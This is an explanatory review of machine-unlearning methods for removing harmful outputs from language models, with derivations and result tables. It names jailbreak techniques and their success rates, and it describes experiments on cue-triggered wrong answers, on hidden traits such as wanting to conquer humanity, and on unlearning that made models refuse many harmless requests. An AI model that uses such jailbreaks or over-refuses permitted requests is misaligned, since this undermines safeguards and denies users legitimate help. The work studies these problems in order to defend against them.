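The gradient on the harmful token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. In ordinary training, $p$ rises towards 1 as the model learns, so the gradient shrinks. In gradient ascent, $p$ falls, so the gradient grows towards 1 and stays there. The loss $-\log p$ is 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred and 13.8 when it is one in a million. It has no upper bound, so $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fgt}}$ has no lower bound, and training keeps reducing the probability of the harmful response however small it already is. A developer has to stop training by hand or rely on the other losses to limit it.

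*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measured this in a run of gradient ascent. The gradient contains a factor of one over the probability of the text to be unlearned, and this factor had passed $10^{17}$ by about the 30th step. The paper concludes that ascent wrongly concentrates on text the model has already largely unlearned, and that the damage to the model's other abilities outweighs the improvement in unlearning.

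In this illustration, the refusal ends up more probable than the nonsense only because it started out more probable. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the same arithmetic would give the nonsense a probability of 0.89. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fgt}}$ does not specify a good answer, or even a readable one.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the general pattern a "squeezing effect". When ascent lowers the probability of one output, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other output was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the penalized output is already unlikely, so continued ascent makes the model increasingly certain of a single alternative. A real training step also changes weights that all prompts share, so the effect can spread from one prompt to another.

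The mismatch loss shifts probability from the harmful responses to random ones, and its gradient shrinks as the random responses become likely. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) similarly adds safe answers to redirect gradient ascent, which it describes as prone to catastrophic collapse because it diverges.

### Results on three models

Yao and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all small by current standards. They avoided the chat version of Llama 2 because it was already aligned. For each model, they sampled 200 harmful prompts from the forget set, 200 unseen harmful prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, and 200 ordinary factual questions from TruthfulQA. A moderation model classified each answer to a harmful prompt as harmful or harmless. As a baseline, they fine-tuned each model on book text without unlearning.

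In the results below, diversity is the share of unique tokens in the output. Reward is a separate model's score for answers to the ordinary questions, and higher (less negative) is better. Similarity measures how close those answers are to the original model's.

| Model | Training | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Diversity, unseen prompts | Reward, ordinary prompts | Similarity, ordinary prompts |
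|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 | −0.78 |
| | Book text | 34.5% | 0.58 | −5.26 | −1.14 |
| | Plain ascent | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 | −1.03 |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 | −0.94 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% | 0.81 | −3.61 | −0.83 |
| | Book text | 16% | 0.57 | −5.41 | −1.47 |
| | Plain ascent | 4% | 0.27 | −3.28 | −1.00 |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 4% | 0.22 | −2.96 | −1.16 |
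| Llama 2 7B | None | 51.5% | 0.36 | −3.34 | −0.42 |
| | Book text | 52.5% | 0.40 | −2.94 | −0.44 |
| | Plain ascent | 1% | 0.96 | −4.25 | −0.69 |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 3% | 0.17 | −3.44 | −1.32 |

On all three models, the harmful rate on unseen prompts fell from about half to between 1% and 7%. The rates on prompts from the forget set were similar, so the change carried over to new questions. For OPT-1.3B, the difference between 3% and 7% is 6 harmful answers against 14, too few to say with confidence that plain ascent works better. The paper's claim to beat RLHF with 2% of the computing time is also based on this model, the smallest of the three.

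A model can apparently get a much lower harmful rate just by becoming bad at answering questions. Training OPT-2.7B on book text as a baseline, without any harmful examples, cut its harmful rate from 52.5% to 16%. When asked how to steal a neighbor's dog, the model trained on books produced scraps of dialogue between characters in a story.

The moderation model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the forget set. Yao and colleagues see this as a reason to expect accurate verdicts, but it also means that the training and the test shared the same notion of harm. In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024) applied the same three-loss method to the two OPT models but judged the outputs with a classifier they had trained on toxic comments. The harmful rate fell from 32% to 8% on OPT-1.3B and from 41% to 11% on OPT-2.7B. So the drop does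 not depend on the original moderation model, though a classifier for toxic comments may well miss dangerous advice in polite language.

Yao and colleagues report that, on ordinary prompts, the unlearned models remained about as useful as the originals and gave similar answers. The reward scores mostly support the claim about usefulness. With the mismatch loss, the OPT models even scored above the originals, which Yao and colleagues attribute to chance in sampling. The similarity scores support the claim about similar answers less well. On Llama 2 with the mismatch loss, similarity fell from −0.42 to −1.32. Arora and colleagues write that similarity rose after unlearning, but in their own results it fell on both models, from −0.66 to −0.94 and from −0.91 to −1.01.

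The reward model also seems to be a weak test here. When asked what happens if you go outdoors in cold weather with wet hair, OPT-1.3B with the mismatch loss replied that "it turns into snow but freezes the trees". The original models also answered these questions poorly, so they had little usefulness to lose. The ordinary test questions came from TruthfulQA, which also supplied the normal training examples, so the scores are little guide to performance on other kinds of task.

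### Blank answers

Most of the harmless outputs in the paper's samples don't answer the prompt. After plain gradient ascent, OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B replied to nearly every harmful prompt shown with only whitespace, and Llama 2 repeated "texttt", a fragment of typesetting code. Yao and colleagues expected something like this, writing that harmless nonsense is the best the method can achieve without examples of good answers. They also show that a developer can train on a fixed refusal in place of the random responses.

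The squeezing effect could plausibly explain the whitespace. A space or a line break is a fairly likely next token in many places, so it will often be the runner-up that gains probability when gradient ascent makes a harmful token less likely. If this happens across hundreds of prompts, whitespace could become the model's response to all of them. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another of their experiments is consistent with it. After they used the method on the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, OPT-1.3B continued passages from the book by repeating the word "Harry".

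Diversity scores should reveal this sort of collapse, and they do for the OPT models with plain ascent, where OPT-1.3B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.10. The paper also omits the fluency score as "not meaningful" when more than 80% of the generated text is one repeated character. That happened for four of the six unlearned models: OPT-1.3B with plain ascent, OPT-2.7B with both versions, and Llama 2 with the mismatch loss.

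However, answers can score high on diversity without being good. Llama 2 after plain ascent has the highest score in the table, 0.96, although its samples are mostly "texttt" strings. Perhaps the measure counted a long string without spaces as one unique word. The method's best case was OPT-1.3B with the mismatch loss, which scored 0.82, slightly above the original model. Some of its replies were proper sentences, such as "There isn't anything in the universe as massive as the solar system" when asked whom to steal money from. Many of its other sample replies were blank or a single word such as "You", and a one-word reply consists entirely of unique tokens.

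A blank answer is good enough for a user who wants to rob a casino, but a person who asks about self-harm may need a reply. Even a developer who only wants to stop harmful outputs would probably prefer a refusal that the user can understand.

### What the loss does not reveal

Yao and colleagues report that the method easily goes wrong. When they trained OPT-1.3B with gradient ascent but without the other losses, the loss on harmful responses rose above 60 within about 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful answers. For example, when asked for insults about someone's smelly hair, it supplied one. It stopped responding to such prompts only after about 1,000 batches.

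The definition of $L$ suggests why the number is misleading. A response with a loss of 60 has a probability below $10^{-26}$, so the model will practically never write that exact response. But the loss does not measure the probability of the many other harmful responses to the same prompt. A single extremely unlikely token is also enough to make the loss on a whole response very large. Yao and colleagues recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply. They therefore judge success by reading or scoring the model's outputs.

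When gradient ascent continued to 1,000 batches without a retain loss, the model also produced nonsense on ordinary questions. Asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the heading "Answer" several times. Yao and colleagues found it generally harder to preserve normal performance than to achieve forgetting, so they added the KL loss.

They also warn that the model can learn a shortcut if the harmful and normal data differ in format. Suppose the harmful examples are questions with answers, while the normal examples are passages from books. Training then rewards nonsense after a question and normal text after a passage. The model can satisfy both by checking the format alone, in which case it would not, in their words, "truly unlearn the concept". To prevent this, they chose TruthfulQA as the normal data because, like PKU-SafeRLHF, it consists of questions and answers.

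### A repetition on Mistral-7B

Gradient ascent is still used in 2026, mainly as a baseline. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) includes it in tests on models that researchers had trained to give a wrong answer when a cue appears. The forget set has 500 pairs, and the retain loss has a weight of 5.

In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B with gradient ascent on 9,000 harmful examples, using a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original on 5,800 other examples. This is close to plain ascent in the 2023 paper, but with several times as many forget examples and a newer model. The loss on the forget set leveled off quickly. The model then degenerated on unsafe topics, for instance by printing one empty answer heading after another, but it stayed coherent on harmless prompts.

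Gradient ascent still produced nonsense with a newer model and more data. Hashemzadeh and colleagues say these outputs are harmless but uninformative. They conclude that this kind of unlearning "shatters the local latent space", meaning it wrecks the model's internal representation of the targeted topics. Their evidence for this is thin, because they describe the outputs of this run in one paragraph, without scores, and report no measurement of the representations. They also had a reason to want gradient ascent to look bad, since their own method trains separate modules on harmful text and keeps the knowledge in those modules so that the model can give safe, informative answers.

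### Did the models forget the concept of harm?

Yao and colleagues infer from the low harmful rates on unseen prompts that the models "forget the concept of harmful behaviors, not merely individual unlearned samples". The part about individual samples is well supported, because a model that had only learned to avoid particular prompts would have kept answering the unseen ones.

The results on unseen prompts do not show that the models unlearned the concept of harm, because those prompts came from the same dataset as the forget set and share its topics and style. The models may have learned to stop answering such prompts while keeping everything they knew about theft or violence. A model that gives no answer to harmful prompts but answers ordinary ones must still tell the two apart somehow, which would be difficult if it had lost the concept of harm.

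The sample outputs hint at what separates the two groups. PKU-SafeRLHF contains a few harmless questions, such as how to reduce the risk of getting hit by lightning. Llama 2 answered that one with "texttt" strings after plain ascent and with whitespace after training with the mismatch loss. The models still answered some offensive questions in the forget set that read like trivia. When asked which country has the dumbest population, OPT-1.3B answered Poland after plain ascent. OPT-2.7B answered that Germany was superior to the rest.

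Both kinds of error would be expected if the models were reacting partly to the style of a question, since TruthfulQA's trivia questions are tidier than the more conversational prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, but a handful of samples can't settle this. Matching the question-and-answer format removes only the crudest version of the shortcut that Yao and colleagues warned about. They accept a similar explanation for their experiment on false answers, where they say the model only needs to learn which kind of question not to answer.

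Testing the model on harmful requests that look quite different from the forget set would give better evidence for the claim. Yao and colleagues suggest that generalizing to a broad concept should also protect against paraphrased prompts, but their harmfulness tests include no paraphrases or jailbreaks. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tested jailbreaks on two later methods that also try to generalize from a list of harmful examples. The attack success rate dropped to nearly zero in some settings, but overall it ranged from around 5% to several tens of percent, and the paper concludes that this kind of unlearning does not generalize well enough to jailbreaks. Although the paper is promoting a rival method, which makes the model forget everything outside a chosen domain, its results are still evidence against the claim, because the responses of a model without the concept of harm should not depend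 so much on how a request is worded.

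## Later methods that train on harmful responses

Plain gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of a harmful response long after the model has stopped giving it, which also makes ordinary answers worse. In 2024, several groups proposed fixes that kept the harmful pairs but changed how training uses them. Some groups started with chat models that already refused direct harmful requests.

### NPO

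Negative preference optimization makes the push fade as a response becomes less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it from DPO. A forget set has only rejected answers, so they delete the term for the preferred answer $y_w$. This amounts to treating the probability of the preferred answer as fixed. Let

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

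be the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. What remains of the DPO loss for a single response is

$$-\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1/(1+e^{z})$. Averaging over the forget set and multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives the NPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

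Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient of plain ascent, with each response multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The paper gives this gradient weight as $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$, using the two probabilities in place of $r$. Dividing top and bottom by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta$ gives the form above. At the start of training $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and the first step is identical to a step of gradient ascent.

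Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-probability of a response has fallen by 50. Then $r^{\beta} = e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$ and $W$ is about 0.013. Plain ascent would still be pushing on that response with a weight of 1, some 75 times as hard. With the same $\beta$, the weight falls as follows:

| Fall in log-probability | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient weight $W$ | 1 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.013 | 0.00009 |

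A smaller $\beta$ delays the slowdown. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

The NPO paper tested the method with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A statistical test compared the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. When the forget set contained 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. On the smallest forget set, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then collapsed. After NPO with a retain loss, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors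 in fluent sentences with wrong facts. None of these runs involved harmful requests, and the paper leaves adversarial prompts to future work.

The slowdown can also come too early. $W$ depends on the probability of the whole response, so small decreases across many tokens can add up to a large one. If the response's log-probability falls by 50, spread evenly over 100 tokens, each token is still about 61% as likely as before, or about 90% if the response has 500 tokens. In both cases NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has almost stopped lowering the response's probability, although the model could probably still write something very similar.

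In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) criticize this family of methods for bias from response length, limited forgetting and a continued need for retain data. They also object that NPO measures progress against a fixed copy of the original model, which becomes a less useful guide as training moves away from it. Their replacement weights each token according to its probability under the current model, and with their $\beta$ set to 1, the weight equals that probability. They report a better trade-off between forgetting and general ability on MUSE and WMDP, though they are promoting their own method over NPO. Other researchers were still using NPO in its original form in October 2026.

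### SKU

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, avoid ascent on the harmful responses altogether. Their method, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), first trains a copy of the model to be harmful, using ordinary gradient descent. It then computes how the copy's weights differ from the original's and moves the original the same distance in the opposite direction:

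$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{bad}} - \theta_o, \qquad \theta_u = \theta_o - \tau$$

Here $\theta_o$ is the original model, $\theta_{\mathrm{bad}}$ the harmful copy and $\theta_u$ the unlearned model. The difference $\tau$ is called a task vector. Earlier researchers had subtracted task vectors to weaken unwanted behavior. The idea is that if adding $\tau$ makes a model more harmful, subtracting it should make the model less harmful.

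SKU trains the copy in a more elaborate way, using three losses. The first teaches it the harmful response to each harmful prompt. The second teaches it harmful responses that belong to other prompts, so it might, for example, answer a question about a neighbor's lawn with advice on robbing a bank. The third, according to the paper's text, drives the copy away from the original model's answers to ordinary prompts, so that the subtraction will reverse this damage.

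That reasoning is doubtful. Near the original weights, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in weights, so it is about as large after subtracting $\tau$ as after adding it. A copy that has drifted far on ordinary prompts should therefore produce an unlearned model that has drifted about as far. The printed equations make more sense than the explanation. In them, the loss is minus the KL divergence and training increases the loss, which keeps the copy close to the original. The loss did help in the experiments, where removing it raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B's answers to ordinary prompts from 24.9 to 30.5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

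Liu and colleagues used the same two datasets as the 2023 gradient ascent experiments, with GPT-4 as the judge of harm. These are their results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Perplexity, ordinary prompts | Similarity to original, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 19.8 | 0.85 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | over 1,000 | −2.12 |
| Ascent and mismatch | 5% | over 1,000 | −2.00 |
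| Plain task vector | 39% | 72.2 | −1.34 |
| SKU | 3.5% | 24.9 | −1.21 |

SKU reduced harmful responses almost as much as gradient ascent did and kept the model's language fluent. Measured by similarity scores, the model's answers to ordinary questions still differed a good deal from the original's. Most of the gain over a plain task vector came from the mismatched harmful responses. Without them, the harmful rate on unseen prompts was 32%. Perhaps these responses teach the copy to be harmful whatever the question, so that the subtraction acts on harmful text in general rather than on particular question-answer pairs.

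The paper includes no jailbreak tests, which it lists as a limitation. In 2026, Yang and colleagues listed task-vector arithmetic with gradient ascent among conventional approaches that may make a model forget too much. The next section gives the scores from a 2026 comparison of SKU with DPO and Eraser, another 2024 method.

### Eraser

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, used unlearning to protect Llama2-chat-7b, a model that already refused most harmful requests, from jailbreaks. They reasoned that a model can't be tricked into revealing something it has forgotten. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and had an uncensored model write the answers, on the assumption that different answers to the same question have much in common.

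Eraser then applies gradient ascent to these answers. Each training pass adds new random text before and after the request, to imitate the text a jailbreak puts around it. This should make the harmful answer unlikely whenever the request appears, whatever surrounds it.

Two further losses repair the damage. Lu and colleagues noticed that a model trained to forget bomb-making could no longer list the uses of potassium nitrate, although the original model gave nine, including fertilizer and food preservation. So they extract the names of things from the harmful answers, ask the original model ordinary questions about them, and train the new model to match its replies. They also collect the original model's refusals of the harmful requests and train the new model to keep refusing in the same way. The full loss is

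$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; \gamma + L_f) + L_h + L_r$$

where $L_f$ is the log-probability of the harmful answers, $L_h$ preserves the harmless knowledge and $L_r$ preserves the refusals. With $\gamma$ set to 2, ascent stops once $L_f$ reaches −2, while the other two losses carry on. (The printed formula adds up $L_f$ over all the tokens of an answer. Almost any answer would then pass the threshold before training began, so the code probably takes an average, in which case −2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.14.) NPO eases off gradually, whereas Eraser switches the push off at a fixed point.

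On AdvBench, Eraser reduced the attack success rate of AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak, from 19.6% to 0.6%. Against PAP, which rewrites requests as persuasive appeals, the rate fell from 67.3% to 8.8%. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks stayed nearly the same, at 63.8% against 63.6%. On the same chat model, the 2023 method of ascent with random responses raised AIM's success rate to 30%, and the resulting model often produced garbled text.

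A control experiment in the paper shows that a jailbreak can succeed less often because training has damaged the model's ability to follow instructions in general. Lu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with random tokens and ran gradient ascent alone. AIM's success rate still fell, to 5.4%, and general accuracy dropped by about two points. When they added the two repair losses, accuracy recovered, but the success rate rose again, to 19%. The harmful text therefore matters in the full method, since the model resisted the jailbreak without losing general ability only when trained on that text.

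This still doesn't show that Eraser erased anything. The method trains the model to refuse, and in the paper's example of an AIM attack, the model declines to explain insider trading and says it is illegal. The tests on new wordings also covered only topics in the forget set.

### The ripple effect

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning some harmful answers also affects topics outside the forget set. They split 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, evenly between training and testing. For each training request they generated a harmful answer and a refusal, and added 1,000 ordinary conversations to the training data to preserve general ability. The training data contained no jailbreaks.

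They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several methods, including their own, Safe Unlearning, which combines the NPO loss on the harmful answers with ordinary training on the refusals and the conversations. The main comparison is with models trained on the same refusals and conversations without the harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on the 100 requests not used in training. AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR search for a jailbreak automatically, and prefilling forces the model to begin with the opening words of a harmful answer.

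| Model | Training | Hand-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Conversations only | 74.2 | 94 | 87 | 73 | 92 |
| | Refusals | 27.3 | 77 | 84 | 65 | 85 |
| | DPO, small β | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 1.7 | 4 | 5 | 26 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversations only | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 |
| | Refusals | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 |
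| | DPO, small β | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 |

Safe Unlearning protected the models almost as well on the unseen requests as on those in the forget set. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect. It also appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, where hand-written jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time after Safe Unlearning, down from more than 40%. RMU and Circuit Breaker, another method that alters the model's internal representations, gave broadly similar results on the two main models.

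DPO did at least as well when $\beta$ was small enough to let the model move far from its starting point. With a larger $\beta$, hand-written jailbreaks still worked 24.1% of the time on Llama. Zhang and colleagues therefore count DPO as an unlearning method when it makes harmful answers sufficiently unlikely. With either loss, the ripple effect seems to come from making harmful answers much less likely.

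Safe Unlearning and DPO at small $\beta$ made Llama refuse more harmless requests. On 250 questions that sound dangerous but aren't, its refusal rate rose from 4% to 29.6% with Safe Unlearning and to 35.6% with DPO. With training on refusals alone, the rate was 4.4%. On Mistral, Safe Unlearning raised the rate only from 2.8% to 7.2%.

### Lost knowledge or a learned category?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities among harmful answers. A jailbreak changes how the model represents a request, which is why training on refusals generalizes poorly to jailbreaks, but the harmful answers remain much alike. When the researchers plotted the model's internal representations, harmful answers on many topics formed a cluster separate from harmless ones, so lowering the probability of some harmful answers could plausibly lower the probability of others in the cluster.

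Harmful answers also share steps and phrases. A training answer on buying a handgun illegally recommends a fake ID, and so does a test answer on smuggling a bomb through an airport. In the test answer, the probability of a token in that step fell from 0.153 to less than one in a million. Probabilities also fell for content that was new to the model. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004.

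They conclude that the model unlearns harmful knowledge it was never trained to forget. But they define harmful knowledge as everything needed to produce a harmful response, including the wording of a racist joke. By that definition, a model loses knowledge whenever it becomes unable to write a certain kind of text, which doesn't establish that it has lost the facts about bombs. Much of their evidence suggests that it has instead learned to recognize a category.

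The word "Here" carries no dangerous information, but its probability at the start of an answer about sabotaging a high-security laboratory fell from 0.23 to about two in a hundred billion. At the start of an answer about business etiquette in Japan, it barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. The model must be distinguishing between the two requests. It also does this when harmful and harmless answers contain the same facts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions that draw on material close to the forgotten answers, such as the legal uses of a VPN or how a city distributes its water. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

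The prefilling results are the best evidence for a deeper change. A model that has only learned to open with a refusal will often continue a harmful answer once somebody has written the first words. The models trained on refusals did so in 85% and 88% of cases, compared with none after Safe Unlearning. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may recognize harmful text while writing it and stop. The perplexity of the unseen harmful answers also rose from below 2 to several hundred thousand, but this result is similarly ambiguous. The model is unlikely to produce such an answer in that context, but it might still use the same facts in another.

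The failures also suggest that the models learned to recognize a category of harmful content. PAIR still succeeded in 15% of cases on Llama and 26% on Mistral, often with open-ended requests, such as one for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to dispersed knowledge, since there are countless ways to argue a false claim but only a few ways to build a pipe bomb. In a wider test on Llama, many failures involved implicit bias or requests whose harmfulness depends on context, such as how to build a chemical sprayer. These requests also look less like the step-by-step instructions in much of the forget set, so a model that had learned to recognize such instructions would probably miss them.

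The model more likely learned to avoid a category of answers than lost facts. Training on a hundred harmful answers is unlikely to have deleted what an 8-billion-parameter model knows about subjects those answers never mention, especially since its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.4 points. That training could easily have taught the model to avoid anything that resembles a guide to committing a crime. This is useful to a developer who wants to remove a harmful behavior, because a small forget set can cover much more than its own topics.

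### Unlearning a behavior before it appears

NPO can also affect a behavior that the model has not yet shown. In *Behavioral Couplings* (October 2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues trained models on documents about three fictitious characters, each with two unrelated traits. Ducky explains science like a cheerful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another character is interested in quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity, and the third likes owls and acacia trees.

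The models showed a character's second trait only after further training on the first. Training on the documents alone did not make them behave like the characters. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to explain science like a rubber duck, it also began telling users to give up their friends. Across the three characters, the second trait appeared in 49% to 93% of this model's responses. It never appeared in models that had the same later training without the documents.

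Hahm and colleagues then inserted a round of NPO between the two stages. Their forget set for each character contained 1,000 questions with responses showing the unwanted trait. They used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and only 50 updates of 16 pairs each. After the second stage, the unwanted trait appeared in none of 100 responses for any of the three characters, while the intended trait appeared in 98% to 100%. NPO suits this task because its weight starts at 1 for every response, including those the model would rarely give.

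The experiment does not show how easily someone could bring the unwanted trait back on purpose, because the later training never rewarded that trait directly. Hahm and colleagues had found that a system prompt could bring out the second trait without further training, but they report no test of such prompts after NPO. They also do not report a run in which NPO targeted something unrelated, so it is unclear whether any extra training at this point would weaken the link between the traits. They describe the result as a proof of principle, because a developer would have to know which behavior to unlearn before the model had shown it.

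## Whether unlearning is a cheap substitute for preference alignment

Yao and colleagues recommend gradient ascent on harmful pairs to developers who cannot afford RLHF. Their argument has four premises:

1. Harmful examples cost less to collect than good answers.
2. Unlearning takes less computing time than preference alignment.
3. Stopping harmful answers matters more than giving good ones.
4. The unlearned model is at least as safe as an aligned one.

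The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If good answers are cheap to collect, or if DPO runs about as fast as unlearning, a developer has little reason to accept a model that replies with whitespace.

### The price of a good answer

The first premise is convincing for a dataset like InstructGPT's, which needed thousands of human demonstrations.

For a harmful prompt, though, a good answer is usually a refusal, and refusals are short and much alike. Yao and colleagues showed how easily a model can be trained to give them. In one variant of their three-loss method, they replaced the random responses with a single sentence, "I can't assist it." OPT-1.3B then gave harmful answers to 1% of the forget-set prompts and 3% of the unseen ones, the same rates as with plain ascent. Its diversity score was 0.82, against 0.10 for plain ascent, so it was no longer producing mostly whitespace.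 They add that a developer could even leave the training unchanged and have a program replace nonsensical output with a fixed sentence.

They also assume that the developer has no other model that could write good answers. This assumption matters because a safety-trained model can write refusals as automatically as an untrained one writes harmful answers. Two of the 2024 methods used such refusals. Eraser collected them from the chat model it was protecting, and the Safe Unlearning experiments generated one for each training request. The 2023 paper itself cites an earlier example of replacing human judgment with a model's, *Constitutional AI* (2022), subtitled "Harmlessness from AI Feedback".

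Some good answers remain expensive, such as a careful reply to someone who mentions self-harm. But training on harmful answers alone doesn't teach the model to give such replies, so a developer who needs them has to pay for them whether they use unlearning or preference alignment.

### Harmful examples that make a model worse

Harmful examples are also less interchangeable than the argument implies. Feng and colleagues studied how much unlearning a particular example changes a model's alignment. They measured alignment by $J(\theta)$, the average score a reward model gives to the answers of a model with weights $\theta$.

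Their setup is a bi-level optimization, meaning one optimization problem nested inside another. The inner problem unlearns an example $x$ with weight $w$ while keeping the model close to its original weights $\theta_o$:

$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta\; w\log p(x;\theta) + \|\theta-\theta_o\|^2$$

The outer problem looks at the resulting change in alignment, $J(\theta(w)) - J(\theta_o)$. At the minimum of the inner problem the gradient is zero, so $w\nabla \log p(x;\theta) + 2(\theta-\theta_o) = 0$. For a small $w$, the weights therefore move by about $-\tfrac{w}{2}\nabla\log p(x;\theta_o)$. Taking the dot product with the gradient of $J$ gives

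$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{w}{2}\,\nabla J(\theta_o)^{\top}\,\nabla\log p(x;\theta_o)$$

Unlearning $x$ improves alignment if making $x$ more likely would lower the reward, which makes the dot product negative. If it would raise the reward instead, unlearning $x$ harms alignment, even if a labeler rejected $x$ as the worse answer.

Unlearning a single rejected answer has almost no measurable effect on alignment, so Feng and colleagues drew 150 groups of 32 and compared Llama 2's alignment after unlearning each group. They used three datasets, covering harmfulness, general helpfulness and hallucination. Alignment improved after unlearning some groups and worsened after unlearning others.

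Differences in token rewards seem to explain much of the difference. On the harmfulness data, unlearning mostly helped when more than 60% of a group's tokens had below-average rewards, and mostly hurt otherwise. This makes sense because a harmful answer usually contains plenty of ordinary, well-written text, and gradient ascent makes that text less likely too.

Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), uses this result to decide which examples to unlearn and how strongly. It starts with the 1,000 to 2,000 examples with the highest predicted gain, then adds more in up to ten rounds and adjusts their weights. In a test on Llama 3.1, examples selected this way worked better than the same number chosen at random. Adding more examples with little predicted gain did not improve results further and sometimes made them slightly worse.

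Selecting the data makes it more expensive than it looks, because computing $\nabla J$ requires a reward model. By the paper's definition, a reward model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, so someone still has to collect good answers. A developer can avoid that expense by using an existing reward model, but the same model would also let them skip one of the three stages of RLHF.

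### Computing time

The best-known figure for how much time unlearning saves comes from a single experiment. Yao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on one A100 GPU, once with unlearning and once with all three stages of RLHF. Unlearning took about 2% as long as RLHF, and roughly as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

Much of the gap in compute comes from comparing gradient ascent with RLHF. In the last stage of RLHF, the model has to keep generating new answers, whereas gradient ascent trains on a fixed set of texts. DPO, which came out in the same year, also trains on a fixed set, but the experiment did not include it.

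Feng and colleagues did time DPO. The table shows how many minutes each method took for one training epoch (a single pass through the data). U2A is applied to gradient ascent here. The time for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, includes training its reward model. DPO and PPO had fewer examples than U2A, so the paper also estimates how long DPO would have taken with the same number.

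| Model and data | U2A | DPO | DPO, same number of examples (estimate) | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, SafeRLHF | 27 | 17 | 29 | 172 |
| Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | 221 | 132 | 295 | 1,068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeRLHF | 18 | 18 | 31 | 186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 270 | 156 | 349 | 1,136 |

Unlearning took 10% to 24% as long as PPO, a much smaller time saving than the one reported in 2023. As run, it was never faster than DPO, but with equal numbers of examples it would have taken 7% to 42% less time. The measurements support the description in the paper's appendix, where the computation required is called "comparable" to DPO's, rather than the main text's claim that U2A is significantly more efficient than both PPO and DPO.

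The actual times are probably the better guide, because a developer cares about the total time needed to reach a given level of safety. On SafeRLHF, DPO reached a higher level of safety with 2,407 pairs than U2A did with 4,069 rejected answers. The time for one epoch may also understate U2A's total training time, since the algorithm can run ten rounds of selection and unlearning.

Neither paper counts the time spent on tuning. Feng and colleagues gave U2A a separate learning rate for each combination of model, dataset and unlearning loss, some as specific as $5.38\times10^{-5}$, but ran the rival methods with the settings from their original papers. Yao and colleagues adjusted their loss weights for each model and ran RLHF mostly on default settings. A method that takes 2% of the time loses part of its advantage if a developer has to run it many times to find settings that work.

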